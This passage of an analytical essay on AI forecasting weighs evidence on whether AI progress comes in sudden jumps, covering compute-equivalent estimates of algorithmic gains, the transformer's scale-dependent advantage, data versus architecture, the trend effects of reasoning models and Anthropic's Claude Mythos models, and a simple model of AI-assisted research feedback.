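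A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless because hindsight can make any change look smooth, as Yudkowsky also argued. The commenter suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, for example whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This question is useful for governments, which may learn of a new method only when a company releases it, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt. Byrnes thinks a single training run could surprise even the people building the new system. None of the AI cases here was that sudden. Even AlphaGo Zero followed three years of work on Go at DeepMind.

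### How strongly the cases favour a bend

The AI cases favour the gradual view, but only moderately. Translation took about two years to switch methods, the transformer left no clear break in the trend, and OpenAI's staff had months to watch reasoning models improve. AlphaGo's early lead owed a lot to hardware. If new methods usually arrived far ahead of old ones, at least one of these methods should have done so more clearly. AI Impacts took a similar view of the general arguments that AGI would be an exception to the usual pattern, finding them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

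However, these are only a few cases, and in most of them people could use a weak version of the new method or combine it with what they already had. They are poor evidence about a method that does nothing useful until it is almost complete and then needs little compute. The first flight across the Atlantic shows that a method can exist for years without affecting a record and then break it by a wide margin. Greenblatt's estimates of 10% to 20% for a jump worth at least two years of progress therefore seem reasonable. A much lower estimate would have to rely on AI Impacts' finding of no jumps in AI, which used a ten-year threshold that was too high to detect a two-year jump.

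## How much past inventions gained, measured in compute

Graphs of AI progress show no clear break when the transformer arrived, but a large gain can occur without one. Researchers estimate that older networks would have needed between about 7 times and more than 300 times as much compute to match the transformer. The range is wide largely because researchers make different assumptions about whether a gain stays the same as training runs get bigger.

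### An estimate from 231 published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text. They began with a scaling law that predicts loss from the number of weights in the network, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

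The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the data. Ho and colleagues then added a yearly efficiency term, which makes each weight and token contribute more in later models. A network with a billion weights might then do as well in 2020 as one with two billion did in 2018. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two kinds of improvement multiply. If the effective number of weights doubled every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

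Their best estimate was close to that, a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They calculated that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Labs also increased their physical compute about a million-fold in that time, which contributed more.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the transformer's share by letting the formula lower the loss of every transformer by one fixed percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%. In this formula, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 5%, so an older network would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The paper estimated that this equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The conference version, from later in 2024, raised the gain to 9.6×,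 or about 23% of the algorithmic gains since 2014 on a logarithmic scale. Buck Shlegeris cited this 23% figure.

Because the percentage is fixed, the transformer's estimated gain barely changes with scale. It is 6.6× for a run of 10²² operations and 7.2× for one a thousand times larger. Ho and colleagues warned that some inventions probably help more at large scales and others less, and that they had never directly observed a gain of even 10,000×. They also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. So the published results couldn't show whether the transformer's gain was constant or one that grew with scale.

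### Retraining the old networks

Gundlach and colleagues trained the old and new networks themselves. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. One of the most useful newer components was a better-placed normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network from becoming too large or too small. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple operation applied to each number as it passes through the network) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Newer schedules for adjusting the size of each training step saved less than 5%.

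Multiplying such results together suggests that a 2017-style transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as a modern one. But a model with four old components put back at once needed only 1.33 times as much. The old parts apparently worked better together than each did alone in a modern network. Combining the gains measured for separate inventions will therefore exaggerate the total. Inventors also tend to report larger gains from their own inventions than other researchers later find.

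Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes to see how the gap between them changed. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights in the transformers and at most about 20 million in the LSTMs. The final experiments took only three days on eight graphics chips. Every tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of an LSTM's loss above the floor, but 18% to 20% of a transformer's, whether modern or 2017-style. Switching from LSTMs to transformers had made the slope clearly steeper, while years of refinements to the transformer had hardly changed it.

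The steeper slope makes the gap widen. At a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. If the curves continue the same way, the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a transformer gain of 60×, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. This makes the two studies look closer than they are, because Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 7.2×. The 60× probably comes from another passage in Ho and colleagues' paper, which mentions a 2020 study of machine translation. In that study, a transformer matched a 2014 system at translating between English and French with 61 times less compute. That result covers only one task, so it doesn't estimate the gain across language models.

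### Two changes that make up most of the total

Like the transformer, a better rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between network size and training text brought a larger gain as compute grew. A rule from 2020 put most of any extra compute into size. With 100 times the compute, a lab that followed it would train a network about 29 times as big on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, the study behind a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each in this case. The old rule did little harm in small runs but more in larger ones, because the imbalance grew with compute.

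The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain from 2012 to 2023, measured at 2023 levels of compute. Because gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
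| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the gain. The total gain of 3,360× works out to about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold implied by a halving every eight months. The earlier study's 22,000× is 6.5 times larger. The difference could come from better data, from many small inventions that weren't counted, or from errors in the slopes.

A researcher who had stayed at small scale would have seen much less progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain in total, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

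The yearly rate of algorithmic progress also becomes harder to interpret, because it depends on the baseline. If a lab trained a bigger transformer every year and invented nothing, its models would seem to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, whose disadvantage grows with scale, but no more efficient compared with other transformers of the same design. Some of what looked like steady invention was therefore the growing benefit of one invention from 2017, the transformer, as labs bought more chips.

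The size of the gain depends on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure requires extending their curve more than 100,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller than they had measured, while keeping the curves in agreement with the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. People have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every version Gundlach and colleagues tried.

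Anson Ho, first author of the earlier study that produced the standard estimate, has largely accepted the point. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they ignored scale-dependence and the quality of training data. He also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 method treats every lab as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower, though Ho doesn't want to rely too heavily on one small experiment. His best guess for all improvements in algorithms and data, including reasoning training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That range is wide enough to cast doubt on any forecast that depends on a precise rate.

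### Why a late invention can gain more

If a gain depends on scale, a single number can't describe it. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). Suppose that the old method's loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−p) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−q). Setting the two losses equal gives

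f(C) = k × C^(1 − p/q)

where k is a constant. The measured slopes were p = 0.067 for the LSTM and q = 0.093 for the modern transformer. The exponent is then 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would never change.

A hypothetical successor could match the transformer at 10²⁰ operations and improve on its slope by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's.

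| Compute the transformer uses | Gain from the successor |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.28× |
| 10²⁰ | 1× |
| 10²² | 3.6× |
| 10²⁴ | 13× |
| 10²⁶ | 48× |

At 10¹⁸ operations, the successor needs 3.6 times as much compute as the transformer, so it looks like a failure. At 10²⁶, the same architecture gains far more than one of Amodei's rare 10× inventions. The rows differ only in how much compute is available when somebody tries it.

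The transformer shows the same effect. If nobody had found it until 2023, switching to it would have brought a gain of 352× at once, compared with 77× in 2017. If effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, those gains equal about 29 and 21 months of progress. The two figures don't compare quite the same transformers, because the 352× is for one that still follows the unbalanced 2020 rule. With the better balance, the gain at 2023 compute would be about 1,300×. AI would have spent six years far behind its actual level and then caught up in one jump, without getting ahead of where it really was in 2023.

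A successor to the transformer with a better slope could bring a larger immediate gain than the transformer did, because it would arrive with far more compute available than there was in 2017. But its slope may not be better. None of the transformer refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested changed the slope much, and a new architecture with the transformer's slope would bring the same gain whenever it arrived.

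Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that more compute makes such inventions easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so the idea would be hard to overlook. If so, a society can't expect to hold back algorithmic progress while it keeps increasing the size of training runs.

Forethought also thinks the list of scale-dependent inventions is too short. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× for a run of 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20× for a run of only 10²⁰. These estimates are far apart, but if either is roughly right, the gain from a design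 that keeps most of the transformer can also grow with compute.

### Inventions that pay only at large scale

An invention that helps only large models can be hard to discover. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study in which a University of Chicago team sorted inventions by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of compute. The team reviewed the published designs of several families of models and ran experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three inventions that help at every scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates from other people's results that the transformer's gain was 10× to 50× at large scale.

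One of the team's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Memory wasn't a problem for those models, so the method seemed to offer little until larger models made it valuable.

Josephson concludes that labs with the most compute have an advantage in finding the best inventions as well as in using them. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders can get.

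The imaginary successor shows how both could be right. A lab could discover it without a run of 10²⁶ operations. Tests at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ would show it going from much worse than the transformer to equally good, and anyone who plotted the two results would see a trend towards it overtaking the transformer at larger scales. But someone has to run the second test after a discouraging first one, which is easier for a lab with compute to spare.

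DeepSeek-V3 is an example of large-scale inventions saving compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the savings to several inventions, including mixture-of-experts, and says that the most important ones work best at scale. But the two companies also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inventions.

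The larger weakness is the small number of examples. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, but nearly all the ones he could find were the transformer and designs derived from it. This supports the claim that one architecture mattered enormously, but it is much weaker evidence for a general rule about large inventions.

### Progress since the transformer

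The transformer accounts for most of any total gain measured from LSTMs. But nearly all the leading language models have used it since about 2018, and they have still improved greatly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tries to account for this improvement. He estimates that better core algorithms contributed perhaps 10×, allowing about 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another 2× for inventions that they left out.

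The 10× leaves out methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. It also leaves out fitting software to particular chips, which can save a lot of money, but the savings can't keep multiplying because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. A commenter's figures support this. In large training runs between 2019 and 2025, chips reached 30% to 55% of their theoretical speed, with no strong upward trend.

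Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while OpenAI's training of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (fitting software to chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

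Only the 6 comes from a published trend. He chose the other three numbers to be plausible and to give the right product, so the check shows only that his account is possible. Someone else could divide the same 600 quite differently. But the total is real, and none of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

Six months earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that data was important. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to teach the skills that people test. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and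 worked answers, and the two largest suppliers of this data each have revenue of about $1 billion a year.

Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether design or data makes more difference. Patel and Han (2026) did roughly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one publicly known model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations from scratch, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

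Moving from the 2019 design and data to the 2025 design and data gave a measured improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15× over six years. If the separate gains from data and design had multiplied, the total would have been 44×. The two gains seem to partly overlap, much as those from the components did in the earlier experiment. Still, the ranking is clear at this scale, and it is the best direct evidence so far that data mattered more than refinements to the transformer.

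This result may not hold for the leading models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering data shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The ten benchmarks are also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which may favour some collections of text over others. Programming tests could give different results.

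A more basic problem is that much work on model design isn't mainly meant to improve efficiency. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Patel and Han think the most important contribution of many inventions was to make much larger runs possible. A small run would hardly show this, because a method might save no compute at 10¹⁹ operations and still be needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations to finish.

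In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Inventions that help more at larger scales can't explain this improvement, because their benefit doesn't grow if the scale stays the same. Better data and better training methods can explain it, because they don't need a larger run.

But data may not keep improving at the same rate. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and people can improve a fixed archive only so far. Companies can also generate new text with AI, but the experiment didn't test how well this works. Millidge thinks that if companies have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models probably still lack the kind of learning that a real AGI would need. Byrnes holds a similar view,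 but he bases it on the brain rather than on how companies spend their money.

### A few large steps or many small ones

In pre-training, the evidence favours one very large step followed by many smaller ones. The switch to the transformer mattered more than the later refinements, even without extrapolation. At a loss of 5.3, the gap between an LSTM and a modern transformer was 7.9×, and the newer components accounted for only 1.33× of that. The 29× that Gundlach and colleagues found at a lower loss is also compatible with the earlier statistical estimate, whose interval reaches 45.7×. The 352× figure is much less certain, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the refinements to have mattered as much as the switch.

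Since the transformer became standard, no single design change has produced a comparable gain. The gains from 2019 to 2025 came from better data selection, mixture-of-experts and many modest improvements. This pattern looks much more like Amodei's picture of labs regularly finding multipliers of different sizes.

This weakens one argument that a new architecture would only continue the existing trend. The argument relies on breakthroughs being common enough for the trend line to include them at a steady rate, as Alexander's list of six landmarks suggests. But if a single architecture produced most of the measured gain, the record contains only one event of that size, which is very little evidence of when the next will come or how large it will be. Forecasters who extend the line are assuming either that another invention as large as the transformer will arrive on time or that smaller inventions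 and better data will make up the difference.

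## What reasoning models and the research advances of 2026 did to the pace

When the transformer appeared in 2017, nobody was scoring AI systems on a broad range of tasks, so researchers have to estimate its effect from loss and small experiments. Reasoning models are easier to study because there are scores for dozens of models from before and after they arrived in September 2024. AI was already improving quickly by then, so although reasoning models were probably not a new architecture, they can still show whether a breakthrough during a period of fast progress causes a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the pace.

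### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The slowest trend was a single straight line. Others curved upwards, and the most extreme would reach infinity on a particular date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed for both a jump and a change of slope.

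A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. Then it added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated the test until the data ran out.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two separate lines, one of them for reasoning models, predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves also predicted well, and they imply that progress will keep speeding up instead of settling at a new rate. The two lines also had some help from hindsight, since nobody outside the labs could have known in June 2024 that reasoning models would need their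 own line.

In newer ECI figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the top score rose by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models. The table compares the lines fitted to the two groups. The non-reasoning line is extended to June 2026, because by then Epoch AI counted every new model as a reasoning model.

| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap in points | Gap in months of old progress |
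|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 9 |
| February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 34 |

If the old trend had continued, AI would have reached its June 2026 level in the spring of 2029. The initial jump from the first reasoning models in September 2024 accounts for only 4.7 of the 18.2 points, or nine months of progress at the old pace. The rest came from the steeper slope, which could not be seen from those first models alone.

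### The speed-up before the first reasoning model

If reasoning models caused all of the acceleration, it should have begun in September 2024, when the first ones came out. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 149 models released up to December 2025 put the start five months sooner. In the best fit, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for that date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the first reasoning models were released.

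The method explains part of the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two halves of the line to meet, so the fit couldn't include a jump. If scores really jumped in September and then rose faster, a line without a jump can reach the higher level only by starting its steep part early. The two lines in the table above cross

4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years

before September 2024, which is early February. A sudden change in September could therefore look like a gradual one that began several months earlier.

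But individual models' scores suggest that something had already changed by the summer of 2024. The table combines ECI scores and METR time horizons that Epoch AI compiled for the earlier analysis.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.5 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 19 |
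| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 91 |

For nearly a year after GPT-4, the top ECI score hardly moved. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one. Compared with the fast year alone, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as quickly, and their lead in June 2026 is about 11 months instead of nearly three years.

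That comparison is probably too unfavourable to reasoning models. It starts from a low point, because other companies had spent the previous year catching up with GPT-4. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Still, the comparison shows how much the estimated effect of a breakthrough depends on which earlier period is treated as normal.

The time horizon hardly jumped when reasoning models arrived. o1-preview reached 22 minutes, only slightly ahead of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six weeks later, the October version of Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, overtook o1-preview. These measurements are imprecise, and the interval for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes. Epoch AI's earlier analysis estimated that progress in the time horizon became about 40% faster from October 2024.

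### More than one cause

The phrase "reasoning model" covers several changes. Epoch AI lists three: the models used more computing power for each answer, were trained with more reinforcement learning, and wrote out their reasoning before answering. AI companies made these changes within a few months of each other, so a trend line can't show how much each one contributed.

Letting a model write thousands of words before it answers can raise its scores at once, which would help explain the jump, but a similar further gain requires the company to pay for still more computing on every answer. Reinforcement learning can improve the model itself, including one that answers straight away. If companies were already using more of it in early 2024, that could explain why the later non-reasoning models also improved quickly. The companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check.

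WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

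If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the speed-up is narrower than it appears from the ECI. WeirdML tests programming, one of the fields where AI has improved most, so a speed-up that disappears when the working conditions change would look more like the result of intensive practice than of a general rise in ability. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have trained their models to do well. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks without such checks.

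### Whether the faster slope started from a low base

Amodei's account of the low early spending on reasoning models suggests that the faster pace could be temporary. If pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning raises the total cost by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that makes the whole project 5.5 times as expensive. If each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement, companies can make the first two quickly and cheaply, but then have to wait until they can afford much larger projects.

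Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, it estimated between 10% and 100%, and xAI's launch presentation implied the top of that range. So at least one company may have used up most of the easy increases in reinforcement learning compute by the middle of 2025. If the faster pace had depended on those increases alone, it should have started to slow soon afterwards.

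The top ECI score rose at nearly the same rate before and after GPT-5. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A closer look at Epoch AI's scores gives a less tidy picture.

| Period | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | o1, 142.7 | 23 |
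| December 2024 to October 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 9 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 21 |

These periods exaggerate the contrast because their boundaries fall where the pace seemed to change, and most of the scores are uncertain by a few points. But the pattern roughly fits an initial burst of progress from reasoning models that partly faded during 2025, followed by gains from another source. Cotra and Denain observe that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, which is consistent with this explanation because loss mainly reflects pre-training. If so, a straight line through all the scores would combine at least two separate gains.

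The faster pace has therefore lasted, at least for the 21 months in Epoch AI's data, but reasoning models may not explain all of it. Progress can also speed up because one-off gains arrive more often. On a graph, this looks the same as a single invention with a lasting effect, but it gives less reason to expect the pace to continue, because researchers have to keep finding new gains.

### Claude Mythos Preview

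In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's progress had sped up before this model. Anthropic measured this with its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

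Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models over time, one before a breakpoint and one after. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the breakpoint. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

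A ratio of 4.3 sounds like a dramatic change of pace, but one model can produce it. Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its earlier models had improved by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above their line. That is a lead of

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

Suppose that this was a one-off gain and the underlying slope never changed. A line from an earlier model to Mythos Preview would still look too steep, because it includes the whole jump. The apparent ratio would be

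1 + (lead in months) / (months since the earlier model)

A single jump of five months would give a ratio of 3.6 measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, and 2.2 measured from Opus 4.5, which came out 4.4 months before Mythos Preview. These are close to the range that Anthropic measured, so the measured ratios can't show whether the slope had changed.

Later models gave better evidence about the slope. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old line. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the Opus models are a smaller class than Mythos. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took it as support for the view that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend because it was larger. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May, scored 155.5 in a comparison on only 11 evaluations, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview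 at 158.3.

The most useful comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, the next model of the larger class, which came out in June 2026. Anthropic gave it a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The table shows how much the score would have risen in the two months between them under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|
| Old slope of 13.6 points a year | 2.3 |
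| Slope 1.86 times as steep | 4.4 |
| Slope 4.3 times as steep | 10.1 |
| Measured gain | 2.4 |

The measured gain almost exactly matches the old slope. Anthropic concluded that its progress was following the same trend as before, "simply shifted up" by the jump. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but METR likewise considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The margin of error for Mythos 5 is about four points in each direction, so a slope 1.86 times as steep remains possible, though one 4.3 times as steep is very unlikely.

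In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, about the same as Mythos 5, and became the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. The result suggests that the gain didn't depend entirely on model size. Either the research behind Mythos Preview also worked in smaller models, or Anthropic used the larger models to help train the smaller one.

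### What caused the jump

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic didn't name the advances because it considered the details too sensitive to publish, but it gave outside reviewers some more information. The public therefore can't tell whether the gains came from one large invention or several smaller ones, or how much a bigger training run contributed.

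Anthropic also had a reason to prefer this explanation. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress, and if AI had caused the jump, that threshold might have been met. The interviews are still evidence, and the models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were clearly weaker than it. But nobody outside the company can independently check how much each factor contributed.

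Whatever the cause, the jump is much less visible across the industry than within Anthropic. The table compares Anthropic's public models with the line through the top reasoning models on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5.

| Model | Release | ECI | Industry line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
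| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

Before June, Anthropic's public models were two to four points behind the industry trend, and Fable 5 brought the company level with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April, so the record in June would have been almost the same without Anthropic's advance. Mythos Preview might briefly have been further ahead in April, but Epoch AI's table doesn't include it.

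This strongly supports the idea that a fast trend already contains breakthroughs. An advance that gave the company that made it five months of progress added almost nothing to the public record, because a competitor had reached a similar level by other means. A company can therefore sincerely report a break in its own trend while the trend across companies stays straight.

### The forecasts and the two cases

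Alexander expects progress to continue at the same rate after a change of paradigm. Mythos Preview fits that forecast well, if its advances were large enough to count as such a change. Reasoning models don't fit it, because progress was faster after them even by the least favourable comparison, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI's two lines give a ratio of 2.2, slightly above the 1.5 to 2 that Kwa guessed for a new architecture with better returns to compute. None of these figures is close to the eightfold speed-up that he thought an AI takeover within a year would require.

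The results may have differed because reasoning models gave companies something new to spend money on, and companies could keep increasing that spending for months or years. The public knows too little about the advances behind Mythos Preview to say whether they offered anything similar. If this explanation is right, an invention is more likely to make the slope steeper when companies can keep scaling it up, and the size of its first gain is a poor guide to its eventual effect.

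Two cases are far too few to estimate how often major advances make the slope steeper. If we start by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, one such case out of two still leaves a 90% interval of 14% to 86%. Even this interval overstates the quality of the evidence, because people chose to study these two cases after noticing an unusual rise in the scores. An invention that kept the old trend going would have attracted less attention.

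Neither case tests Byrnes's prediction, because companies could apply reinforcement learning to language models they already had, so even the early versions were useful.

The rate of improvement may also have changed since Anthropic's July results. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

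## Whether AI doing AI research makes a speed-up compound

If AI is helping to build its successors, as METR thinks it is at Anthropic, then a breakthrough that makes AI more capable may also make it better at research, which would bring the next breakthrough sooner. The earlier estimates of time saved left this out because they assumed that progress returns to its old rate after a breakthrough.

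### A simple model of the feedback

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling S is worth as much as doubling the compute. The simplest model of the feedback is

dS/dt = c × S^p

The left side is how fast S is rising. The constant c sets the general pace, and p is how strongly improvements in software speed up further improvement. Better AI gets more research done, which raises p, but the remaining ideas take more work as the easy ones run out, which lowers it. If these effects cancel, p is 1 and S grows by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, the percentage falls over time. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and S reaches infinity in a finite time.

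Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before that date. But the time left until then is a convenient measure of how close AI is to improving extremely fast:

time left = S^(1 − p) / (c × (p − 1))

Suppose c is 1 a year and p is 1.5. When S is 1, there are 2 years left. An invention that doubles S then cuts this to 1.41 years, saving 0.59 years, or seven months. If the same invention arrives when S has already reached 4, only 1 year is left and it saves 0.29 years, or three and a half months. The months saved shrink as the trend gets steeper, as they did in the simple formula for time saved. But in both cases the invention removes 29% of the time left, because the share is 1 − 2^(1 − p), which doesn't depend on S.

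With feedback of this strength, a one-off gain in software also makes the slope steeper. Doubling S from 1 to 2 raises its growth rate from 100% to 141% a year, and the invention shortens the wait exactly as much as a 41% increase in c would have. The table compares the invention with larger changes to the feedback itself.

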